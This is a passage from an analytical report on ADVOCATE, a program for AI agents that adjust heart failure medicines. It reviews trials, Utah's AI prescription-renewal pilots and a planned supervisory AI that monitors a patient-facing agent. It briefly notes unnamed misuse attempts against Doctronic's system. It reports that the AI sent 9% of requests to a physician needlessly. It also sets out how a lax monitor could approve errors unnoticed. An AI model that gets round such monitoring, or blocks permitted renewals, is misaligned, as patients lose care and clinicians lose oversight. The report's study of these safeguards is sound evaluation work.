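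The same analysis gives a useful standard for judging an agent. Two weeks after randomization, 43% of patients were taking at least 90% of the full doses on average, 49% were taking between half and 90%, and 8% were taking less than half, even though all of them had frequent visits and a protocol that called for full doses by then. An agent that left half of its patients somewhat below target would therefore not necessarily be treating them poorly.

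The examinations may still be needed if an agent adjusts the doses, because they may have kept rapid titration safe even if they had no other benefit. Doctors looked for swollen legs, listened to the lungs and took blood on a fixed schedule. ADVOCATE's agents can ask about swelling and read a home scale, but they need someone else to draw blood.

### Results by ejection fraction

STRONG-HF accepted patients with any ejection fraction. About two-thirds of patients had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Pagnesi and colleagues compared deaths and heart failure readmissions within 180 days:

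| Ejection fraction | Rapid titration | Usual care | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 17.4% | 23.7% | 6.3 points (−0.2 to 12.9) |
| Above 40% | 10.7% | 23.3% | 12.5 points (3.7 to 21.3) |

The benefit did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.27), and the intervals overlap widely, although the estimate was twice as large in patients with higher ejection fractions, for whom there is less evidence supporting the drugs. The effect on readmissions alone was nearly identical in the two groups, at 7.8 and 8.4 points. Deaths fell from 17 with usual care to 6 with rapid titration in patients with higher ejection fractions, but did not fall in the others (31 with usual care, 33 with rapid titration). Because there were so few deaths, and some were from COVID-19, this difference is more likely to be due to chance than to a biological effect.

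On the most cautious reading, the benefit held across the ejection fractions that were well represented in the trial. Only 163 patients (15%) had an ejection fraction of 50% or more, which is too few to conclude that an AI agent should raise all three drug classes to full dose in patients with preserved ejection fraction.

ADVOCATE's patients will differ in other ways too. STRONG-HF's patients were 63 on average, had just been very ill and had shown that they were responding to treatment, because the trial enrolled only patients whose NT-proBNP had fallen. Hardly any took an SGLT2 inhibitor. Patients who are stable at home and already take that drug start at lower risk, so the same dose increases would prevent fewer events.

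### Three trials of remote monitoring

An agent would have to do this work from a distance, and researchers have been testing remote care for heart failure since long before LLMs. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 randomized trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and heart failure readmissions. Three of the larger trials help to explain why:

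| Trial | Patients | Who handled the readings | Result with monitoring and with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF (US) | 1,653 | Clinicians reviewed answers that patients gave to an automated phone line | 52.3% and 51.5% died or returned to the hospital within 180 days |
| BEAT-HF (California) | About 1,500 | Nurses in a call center phoned patients and their physicians | 50.8% and 49.2% returned to the hospital within 180 days |
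| TIM-HF2 (Germany) | 1,571 | Physicians and nurses at a center open day and night managed patients | 7.9 and 11.3 deaths per 100 patients per year |

In Tele-HF, people who had recently left the hospital were supposed to call every day and answer questions about their weight, symptoms and general health. *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure*, a review that describes the trial, reports no significant difference in deaths or readmissions. I.M. Matters' *Telemonitoring no more effective than usual care after hospitalization* (2010) reports that about 14% of patients never used the system and only about 55% were still using it at least three times a week at the end. Use was this low even though the researchers encouraged patients and gave them considerable support.

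BEAT-HF added nurses to remote monitoring. Its protocol, *A remote monitoring and telephone nurse coaching intervention to reduce readmissions*, describes lessons about heart failure before discharge, nine coaching calls from nurses over six months, and home equipment that sent in weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms. A nurse called when a reading crossed a preset limit. The program did not reduce readmissions either, and only about half of the patients kept up the monitoring, according to *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*.

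Remote monitoring worked better in TIM-HF2. The trial enrolled patients who had been hospitalized for heart failure within the past year and did not have major depression, and its telemedical center provided physician-led care 24 hours a day (DZHK, 2018). Monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays, compared with 24.2 days under usual care. Their death rate was 30% lower, or one fewer death for every 29 patients monitored for a year.

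The choice of patients probably matters as well as having physicians available around the clock. TIM-HF, an earlier German trial, used the same kind of center, with heart failure specialists and nurses available at all hours, but did not reduce deaths over an average of 21.5 months, according to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*. The researchers then looked back through the data for the kinds of patients who seemed to benefit. The size of TIM-HF2's effect is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its reduction in deaths runs from 4% to 50%, so the true reduction could be much smaller than the estimate.

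One year after the monitoring ended, the two groups no longer differed, according to *Mortality and morbidity 1 year after stopping a remote patient management intervention*, but that follow-up was too small to be conclusive. If the finding is right, patients would need an agent for as long as they have the disease, not just for a few months after a hospital stay.

### From a reading to a new dose

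A weight or blood pressure reading helps only if the patient takes it, someone notices that it matters, a clinician changes the treatment, and the patient follows the change. Losses at each step compound because each step depends on the one before it.

Suppose that 55% of patients send readings regularly, as in Tele-HF, and that staff follow up on 80% of the important ones. If half of those follow-ups lead to a new prescription and 80% of patients take it as directed, monitoring changes treatment in about 18% of the cases where it should (0.55 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80). Only the 55% comes from a trial. The other figures are guesses, but even though they are fairly generous, most of the potential benefit is still lost.

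An agent that could write prescriptions would mainly improve the two middle steps. If it followed up on every important reading and always changed the treatment when it should, the total would rise to 44% (0.55 × 0.80). The largest remaining loss would then be the patients who stopped sending readings. An agent with a friendly voice might keep more of them involved than Tele-HF's phone line did, but ADVOCATE's developers have not yet shown this over six months.

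Monitoring programs are also designed to detect patients who are getting worse, so they can overlook stable patients on low doses, as can Tempus's planned software. In STRONG-HF, by contrast, doctors considered stable patients below the full dose to need a higher one.

The American trials appear to have missed an opportunity to improve patients' drug treatment. In Tele-HF, 79% of patients were on a beta-blocker but only 33% were on an MRA, according to *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*. A program designed mainly to start those drugs and raise their doses might have had a different result. That is a reasonable hope for ADVOCATE, but the monitoring trials did not test it.

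### A voice assistant that adjusted insulin

The closest test of ADVOCATE's approach was a diabetes trial at four Stanford primary care clinics (NCT05081011), in which a voice assistant talked with patients at home and changed their insulin doses without a clinician approving each change. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. They randomly assigned 16 to the assistant and 16 to standard care for eight weeks.

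Patients in the assistant group received an Amazon smart speaker. A clinician first chose the starting insulin dose, the target range for morning blood sugar and the instructions for changing the dose. Each day, the patient spent about two minutes telling the speaker how much insulin they had taken and what their blood sugar was, and it told them what dose to take next. The other group also got a speaker, but it only reminded them to fill in an online log.

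| Result after eight weeks | Assistant | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average adherence to insulin | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Patients who reached their blood sugar goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in morning blood sugar (mg/dL) | −45.9 | +23.0 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average number of diabetes visits | 1.3 | 1.3 |

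The last two rows are the most encouraging for ADVOCATE because they show the kind of saving in clinicians' time that ARPA-H hopes for. Patients with the assistant had more than four times as many dose changes but no more visits, and 11 of the 16 had no contact with the research team after enrolling. Clinicians adjusted the protocol for four patients, once each.

The difference in time to the optimal dose is statistically significant (P = 0.006), but its true size is uncertain. The difference in the share of patients who reached their goal is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 21 to 91 percentage points. Blood sugar got worse in the standard-care group, which makes the assistant look better than it would have compared with a clinic that adjusted doses more often.

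The adherence result is the weakest. It relied on patients' own reports, so someone who took their insulin but forgot to log it online was counted the same as someone who skipped it. Talking to a speaker for two minutes may be easier than filling in a form. The researchers also randomized 39 people but analyzed only the 32 who completed enrollment, so the two groups may have differed from the start in ways nobody measured.

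Sixteen patients are too few to show much about safety. The assistant responded to 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar by cutting the dose, and the standard-care group had 10 mild episodes. Nobody in either group had a severe episode, but with only 16 patients, the true risk of one over eight weeks could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper bound).

The assistant also followed fixed rules from a published guideline and was not an LLM. Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design it to decide doses independently. The trial therefore supports keeping dosing in written rules, as Atman Health and UpDoc do, more than it supports letting a model reason about the dose. Shrestha traces UpDoc's insulin product to this trial. However, the company did no clinical testing of the version that the FDA cleared, so the 32 patients were using an earlier system.

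Insulin is also easier to adjust than heart failure drugs, because its effect on blood sugar shows within days, while the benefit of heart failure drugs is to prevent hospital stays months later.

### When patients ignore the software

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, describes a trial in which insulin-dosing software did not keep blood sugar in range any longer than an ordinary dose calculator did. The software learned from each patient's previous doses and suggested how much insulin to take with meals. Unsworth and colleagues had adults with type 1 diabetes use each tool for 12 weeks, in random order, and analyzed data from 33 of them.

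Participants accepted 78.7% of the learning software's suggestions and 93.5% of the calculator's. They may have rejected good suggestions out of distrust, which would mean the trial did not test the software fairly. They may also have been right to reject some of them, and the trial's results can't distinguish these explanations. An ADVOCATE agent can change a prescription but can't ensure that the patient takes the medication.

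Research on LLMs in live heart failure care is at an earlier stage. In the English pilot trial that Navarese and colleagues described, a cardiologist reviewed every dose that GPT-4 recommended. Kaiser Permanente expects its ADVOCATE study to be the first and largest randomized assessment of agentic AI for heart failure care in the US.

### How many patients a trial needs

ADVOCATE's last phase is supposed to compare agents directly with usual care. Whether that comparison can show a difference depends mostly on how many patients would have an event under usual care.

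Take a trial in which 20% of patients under usual care die or return to the hospital, and the agent reduces this to 16%. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The numbers give 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,440 patients per group and 2,880 in all.

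Kaiser Permanente plans to enroll about 2,500 patients, 1,250 per group. The table gives what a trial of that size could show, first using the event rates from STRONG-HF and then assuming an agent that prevents one in five events among patients at different levels of risk.

| Events with usual care | Events with the agent | Patients needed per group | Power with 1,250 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
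| 23.3% | 15.2% | 370 | Over 99% |
| 20% | 16% | 1,440 | 74% |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 | 42% |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 | 23% |

Kaiser Permanente's trial is therefore a reasonable size if it recruits high-risk patients but far too small if it recruits stable ones. ARPA-H allows both, since health systems may enroll patients at outpatient clinics or in the hospital before discharge. Recruiting at discharge would make a clear result much more likely, but that result would apply less well to the stable outpatients who make up most of the market for such an agent.

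Patients who don't use the agent dilute the effect. If 55% use it and the rest get no benefit, a fall from 20% to 16% becomes a fall from 20% to 17.8%, and the trial needs almost 5,000 patients per group. Analyzing only the people who used the agent would bring back the bias that randomization is meant to remove, because they are likely to be the more careful patients.

Assigning whole medical centers instead of individual patients would also make the trial less precise. With 21 centers and about 119 patients in each, even a slight tendency for patients at the same center to have similar outcomes (a correlation of 0.01) would leave the trial with only as much information as about 1,150 independently assigned patients. If two agents reach the final phase and the 1,250 places are split between them, the trial's power to detect a fall from 20% to 16% drops to 58% for each agent.

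Combining the results from Duke and Kaiser Permanente would help, though how much depends on how many patients Duke enrolls. It should be possible because ARPA-H wants the health systems to run their trials independently but with standardized methods.

### Fitting a trial into 15 months

Phase 2 lasts 15 months, including up to three for health systems to get started. If startup takes all three, analysis takes two and every patient is followed for six, four months remain for enrollment. Kaiser Permanente would then have to enroll 625 patients a month, or about 30 at each of its 21 centers. By comparison, STRONG-HF enrolled about 20 a month across 87 hospitals.

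That comparison is a little unfair to Kaiser Permanente, which can search its own records for suitable patients and, unlike STRONG-HF, does not have to coordinate 14 countries or enroll people within days of an emergency. The pandemic also fell in the middle of STRONG-HF. Still, 30 patients a month at every center is a lot for a trial that asks sick people to let an AI help with their drugs. A pilot study is supposed to come first, and if it runs within the same 15 months, it will leave even less time for the main trial.

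Shorter follow-up would leave more time for enrollment but would miss much of the benefit. Within 90 days, about 10% of STRONG-HF's rapid-titration group (55 patients) and 13% of its usual-care group (72 patients) had died or returned to the hospital for heart failure. A new trial would need about 1,500 patients per group to detect that difference, four times as many as with 180 days of follow-up. Kaiser Permanente's trial would have only a 72% chance of detecting it, even if the agent worked as well as STRONG-HF's doctors.

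A better solution is to follow patients for different lengths of time, as the first TIM-HF trial did by closing on a fixed date. Kaiser Permanente could enroll patients for seven months, end the trial three months later and count every event up to then. Follow-up would range from three to ten months, with an average of six and a half. An analysis of the time to each patient's first event can use all of that information. Kaiser would then need to enroll about 360 patients a month, which is still fast but more believable.

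None of these schedules allows a trial large enough to show a reduction in deaths. If an agent reduced deaths by the raw difference in STRONG-HF, from 9.6% to 7.7% in six months, a trial would need about 3,600 patients per group to detect it.

Changes in prescribing would be much easier to detect. If 5% of patients under usual care reached full doses of their drugs and the agent raised this to 15%, about 140 patients per group would be enough to detect the difference. Kaiser Permanente did not name a main outcome when it announced the trial. Doses would be a sensible choice for an early result, because STRONG-HF linked higher doses with fewer readmissions. But an agent could do well on this measure by raising doses in people who cannot tolerate them, so the researchers would also have to report high potassium, kidney injury and falls in blood pressure. They would have to test both groups'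 blood on the same schedule, or the agent's patients could look worse only because they were tested more often.

A trial of this size can detect common harms but not rare ones. If none of the 1,250 patients given the agent suffered a particular injury, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 400. Among the 7.7 million Americans with heart failure, that would be about 19,000 people.

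## Evidence from AI systems already treating patients

AI renews prescriptions in Utah, and a second system there has issued new prescriptions for acne since October 2026. The first results are encouraging for routine renewals, but they cover few patients, come mostly from the company itself and date from when physicians approved every prescription. Utah's renewal systems are not allowed to change doses. A much larger program at Mass General Brigham adjusted doses remotely, but people ran it using written algorithms.

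### Doctronic's renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules so companies can test AI products under supervision. The first clinical product it authorized came from Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions and offers video visits with doctors. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start patients on new drugs, change treatment plans or renew controlled substances.

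The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the software renews a prescription. The patient proves their identity, uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. The software checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that shares pharmacy records. If the drug still seems appropriate, the software approves the renewal. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a physician.

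The agreement reduces physician review in three stages. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, so Doctronic may be planning less review at that stage than the agreement describes.

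Utah has since changed the condition for leaving the first stage. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of cholesterol pills could have allowed blood thinners to leave the first stage too. The new rule is better, but how much better depends on how Utah groups the drugs. The original drug list puts nearly all heart drugs in a single class. If Utah uses those classes, 250 renewals of common blood pressure pills could still allow the drugs that Ruth takes for heart failure to leave the first stage.

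Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first stage. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

### How often physicians agreed

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table shows the published percentages as numbers per 100 requests.

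| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Renew | More information was needed | 6 |
| Pass to a physician | The AI was right to do so | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | The AI was too cautious | 9 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals the AI recommended. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

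Assuming that physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the "too cautious" cases, Doctronic's AI matched their decisions 85 times in 100, while a program that approved every request would have matched them 74 times. Cohen's kappa is about 0.61, far above the score that the free version of ChatGPT got on beta-blockers in the Athens study, although that was a different task.

However, the physicians worked for Doctronic and reviewed recommendations the AI had already made, which makes agreement more likely. They also relied on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask a patient about fainting, the physician might approve the renewal without knowing that anything was missing, and the case would count as agreement.

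A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. This figure is less impressive than it looks because the second physician apparently did not recheck renewals the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the approval rate.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors often differ over whether a patient needs another test before a refill. But two doctors working from a patient's incomplete answers can agree and both be wrong. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could address this by having outside physicians interview some of the patients again.

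Utah's pilots also have different standards for agreement. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, must exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's review plan lists agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. If the two companies count agreement the same way, Doctronic's 91% and its 97% after the second review would both fall below Legion's thresholds.

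The 28% of requests that went to a physician also matter for ADVOCATE, which is supposed to save clinicians' time. A service that called 1,000 heart failure patients a week and referred the same share would give clinicians 56 cases every working day. Without the overly cautious referrals, there would still be about 39. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would save more time, but the published agreement figures would no longer apply to the system in use.

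TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that once a health system has accepted an AI product, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than the product first faced. Mello sits on Utah's advisory group for healthcare AI.

### Heart failure drugs without the medical record

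Doctronic's original list of 192 drugs covers all four core classes for heart failure, with sacubitril–valsartan, the beta-blockers carvedilol and bisoprolol, the MRA spironolactone, and two SGLT2 inhibitors. It also includes the diuretic furosemide, so Ruth could ask the AI to renew all her heart failure drugs.

Doctronic would have less information about Ruth than an ADVOCATE agent would. A pharmacy record shows which drugs she collected, but not her potassium, her kidney function, or a hospital doctor's note telling her to stop one of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's renewals are meant to treat. The office still decided not to require access to the patient's full medical record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book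 a free video visit, and record the reason if they decline.

The office had good reasons to avoid a strict requirement. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and those patients may have no recent record to share. Doctors, pharmacists and telehealth companies often refill prescriptions without checking the full record too. A patient who can't get a refill may stop taking the drug, which can be more dangerous than renewing it with incomplete information.

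The office's other main argument was that the full record would add little because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument is weaker, because the list in the agreement includes spironolactone, which, like other MRAs, requires regular potassium and kidney checks. Utah has since reported removing two drugs, but spironolactone was not one of them, so the AI can probably still renew it.

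The same memo proposes extra safeguards for several other drugs. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, Doctronic would need a recent blood test on file around the first refill and a physician visit at about 90 days. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the request to a physician. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and has since done so. But it proposed no blood test for spironolactone.

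Doctronic's AI asks whether patients have had the appropriate tests, but Ruth could truthfully answer yes without knowing that her potassium was 5.8. A careful system would ask for her potassium level, or refuse to renew the drug until it had the result from the lab.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription requires reassessing side effects, drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also objected to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe and effective.

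Utah refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still approving every renewal. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state's response answers the objection to the first stage, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen once the AI no longer needed prior approval.

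### No serious incidents, so far

About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed.

This is limited evidence of how safe the AI is on its own, because a physician could stop any bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The company also can't report an injury it hasn't heard about. If Ruth went to the emergency room with high potassium two months after a renewal, the hospital might treat her without contacting Doctronic or linking the problem to the refill.

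There are too few patients to rule out uncommon harms. If none of 250 patients had a serious injury, and the company would have heard about any that occurred, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If none of the 1,000 patients in the second stage had one either, that limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 1 in 420. That might be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for a drug that millions of people take.

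Outside security testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users much less likely and that fixed blocks prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The office did not describe the attacks or publish Doctronic's response with its summary. An ADVOCATE agent could be a more attractive target because it would also have access to hospital records and ordering systems, although few people would try to trick it into giving them more carvedilol.

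There is also no good evidence yet that the pilot improves health. Patients and pharmacists have mentioned convenient hours, quick replies and help in several languages. The state had planned to measure most of the benefits after it knew more about safety.

Measuring those benefits will require a comparison group. Suppose 90% of Doctronic's users refill their drugs on time, compared with 75% of other patients. The AI might have caused the difference, or its users might already have been more likely to refill on time. Someone who photographs a pill bottle and completes an online questionnaire is already trying to get a refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recognized this problem in its memo, describing the self-selection of users as unknown. Offering the service to a random half of eligible patients and comparing everyone in both halves would give a much clearer answer.

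### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's AI goes further than Doctronic's because it can prescribe a drug the patient has never used. The company announced the Utah pilot on 5 October 2026. The AI may treat only mild acne, and it must choose from a list of approved topical drugs.

Adults in Utah verify their identity, answer questions and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how physician review becomes lighter:

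| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation and side effect |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. Nolla does not appear to have published any results yet, which is unsurprising after two months.

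Using two independent reviewers improves on Doctronic's design because both see every case, not only the disputed ones. But the standard for serious adverse events is easy to meet with acne creams, which rarely lead to hospitalization. Even with no events in 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The standard for agreement with physicians is harder to meet, because an AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases.

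### Dose changes at UpDoc and Mass General Brigham

UpDoc's software comes closer to ADVOCATE's task because it changes doses. Stanford Health Care, Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health use it. For its FDA-cleared insulin product, clinicians approve the dosing plan in advance but not each dose change.

These hospitals could provide the most useful evidence, but UpDoc does not appear to have published patient outcomes or error rates from any of them. The customer list shows that well-known hospitals found the product worth trying, but not how many patients use it, how often clinicians have to step in, or whether blood sugar improves. The published evidence is still the 32-patient trial of an earlier system.

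Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, has published far more data on remote dose changes, but people rather than an AI system made those changes. *Results of a Remotely Delivered Hypertension and Lipid Program in More Than 10 000 Patients* (Blood, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that enrolled 10,803 patients, 3,658 of them for high blood pressure and 8,103 for high cholesterol, with some in both groups. Pharmacists and staff without clinical licenses contacted patients and followed standard algorithms for adjusting drugs, with support from cardiovascular specialists.

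| Average change after 12 months | Drug adjustment | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | −9.7 | +0.2 |
| LDL cholesterol (mg/dL) | −37.5 | −10.2 |

These large improvements suggest that written rules can guide remote treatment for thousands of people without a doctor making every decision. That supports the approach of Atman Health and UpDoc. The program did not test whether an LLM can replace the staff who talked with the patients.

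The researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random. People who accepted drug adjustment may have been more willing to take pills, change their diets and answer the phone. Dropouts could also make the averages look better, because patients who stop responding are less likely to have a blood pressure reading a year later. The effect of offering the program to everyone is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

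High blood pressure and cholesterol are also easier to manage remotely than heart failure. Staff can usually judge progress by a single number, and few patients are in immediate danger if their cholesterol drug is a little too strong. Raising the dose of a heart failure drug such as an ARNI depends on several measurements and the patient's symptoms.

### Renewing a dose and raising it

Suppose that Ruth needs a refill of her middle dose of sacubitril–valsartan and is also due to move to the full dose. The same drug presents two quite different decisions:

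| | Renewing the middle dose | Raising to the full dose |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth's history shows | She has tolerated this dose | Nobody knows how she will react to the new dose |
| Harm from wrongly saying yes | She keeps taking a drug that may no longer be safe | Her blood pressure may fall too far, or her potassium may rise |
| Harm from wrongly saying no | She may run out of a drug that protects her heart | She stays on a less effective dose for longer |
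| Checks afterward | Often none until the next refill | Blood pressure and a blood test within weeks |

For a stable patient, renewing a prescription is usually less risky than raising the dose because the patient's response to the drug is already known. Raising the dose creates a new risk, as the cases of high potassium in STRONG-HF's rapid-titration group suggest.

But waiting carries different risks in the two cases. An agent that isn't sure whether to raise Ruth's dose can usually wait a week and check again. If it isn't sure about a refill and Ruth has two pills left, waiting could interrupt her treatment. A renewal system therefore needs a physician who can respond quickly, while a titration system needs a way to keep temporary delays from becoming permanent.

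Utah also treats renewals and dose changes differently. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the renewal pilots leave every dose change to a physician, and the office has so far kept unstable patients and higher-risk treatments that need continuous monitoring out of its pilots. Many of ADVOCATE's patients would be excluded for one of those reasons. Doctronic's record can help show whether an AI identifies patients correctly, asks about side effects and involves a physician when needed, but not whether it chooses the right new dose.

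ADVOCATE could still adopt Utah's method of reducing physician review in stages, but it would need different criteria for moving between stages. Among 100 patients like those in STRONG-HF, about 16 serious adverse events would occur within 90 days even if the agent made no mistakes. The agent would then fail Nolla's requirement of zero such events, so a heart failure trial has to compare the event rate among the agent's patients with the rate among similar patients in usual care.

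## Whether a supervisory agent can catch errors

ARPA-H wants a supervisory agent so that clinicians don't have to approve everything a patient-facing agent does. In one published test, an AI system checked medical text against patients' records about as well as doctors did. But a supervisor that met ARPA-H's targets could still raise more false alarms than correct ones, and it might miss errors that both agents are prone to make.

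### Why a second AI

Suppose an agent calls 1,000 patients a week and a clinician spends five minutes reviewing each decision. The reviews would take about 83 hours a week, the work of two full-time clinicians. One clinician could cover about 480 patients a week, however many calls the agent could make.

ARPA-H says the supervisory agent's main goal is to get past this arrangement. Akshay Chaudhari, a Stanford radiology professor, makes a similar argument about STEWARD, a Stanford project that appears to be the university's part of ADVOCATE. He told Vuong (2026), in *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*, that demand for healthcare exceeds what physicians can provide.

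Human reviewers can also miss errors. *ClinGuard* (2026), which proposes a rule-based supervisor for clinical AI, points out that human review depends on attention and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly checking it. A clinician who reviews 200 proposals a day, nearly all of them sensible, may well approve a dangerous one.

### What the supervisor has to do

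The supervisory agent receives what the patient tells the patient-facing agent and what that agent proposes. ARPA-H wants it to assess how accurate the output is, how uncertain the reasoning behind it is, how urgently the patient needs care, and how much harm could come from acting or doing nothing. It then lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the patient-facing agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor has to impose a hard stop and switch that agent into a "safe mode".

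ARPA-H does not define safe mode, and a version that froze all the agent's functions could hurt people. If the agent had raised Ruth's spironolactone dose three days earlier, the freeze could cancel the potassium test that makes the increase safe. A better version would stop new prescriptions but keep the tests running and send the results to a nurse. A full shutdown might also affect every patient at once, so a clinic would need enough staff to do by hand the work the agent had taken over.

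The supervisor must also keep a log of everything the agent does, follow changes in guidelines, and send regulators data with patients' identities removed. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify it as a tool for monitoring medical AI in general. These are the supervisor's main targets:

| Measure | Phase 1A | Phase 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the patient-facing agent's accuracy | Above 85% | Above 95% |
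| Recognizing high-quality treatment recommendations | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Measuring the rate of hallucinations | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Judging the uncertainty of a clinical inference | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Judging acuity and the risk of an intervention | Above 90% | Above 97% |
| Judging whether tasks go to the right member of the care team | Above 90% | Above 97% |
| Quality of summaries for clinicians (out of 100) | Above 80 | Above 95 |
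| Response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

The first target has the same flaw as the triage target for the patient-facing agents. If an agent makes serious errors in 3% of its actions, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time and pass. The evaluator, the Johns Hopkins laboratory, can prevent this by separately measuring sensitivity, the share of errors the supervisor catches, and specificity, the share of acceptable actions it lets through. ARPA-H doesn't ask for either measure in its table.

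The hallucination target is also ambiguous. A supervisor could correctly report that 4% of an agent's statements were invented while flagging the wrong statements.

### Stanford's three stages

According to ARPA-H, Stanford is building a "compute-escalating" pipeline, in which each stage uses more computing power than the one before. The first stage filters outliers, the second applies rules, and the third is an auditing agent that does "deep research" on a case. The system gives its reasons claim by claim, so a clinician can see which statement it flagged as doubtful.

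Stanford does not appear to have published the design in more detail. The table shows how such a pipeline might handle four mistakes in Ruth's care.

| The patient-facing agent's mistake | What would probably catch it |
|---|---|
| Prescribes 250 mg of carvedilol instead of 25 mg | Outlier filter, because hardly any patient takes such a dose |
| Raises spironolactone when her potassium is 5.8 | Rules, because potassium is above the limit |
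| Raises sacubitril–valsartan despite a ten-year-old note about throat swelling | Auditing agent, if it finds the note and recognizes angioedema |
| Holds her dose for a sixth month without a good reason | Perhaps nothing, because each hold looks normal |

A supervisor that examines one action at a time could miss a patient who stays below the target dose for too long, as could UpDoc's check on proposed actions. Stanford could add a rule that flags any patient who has gone 60 days below the target dose without a recorded reason.

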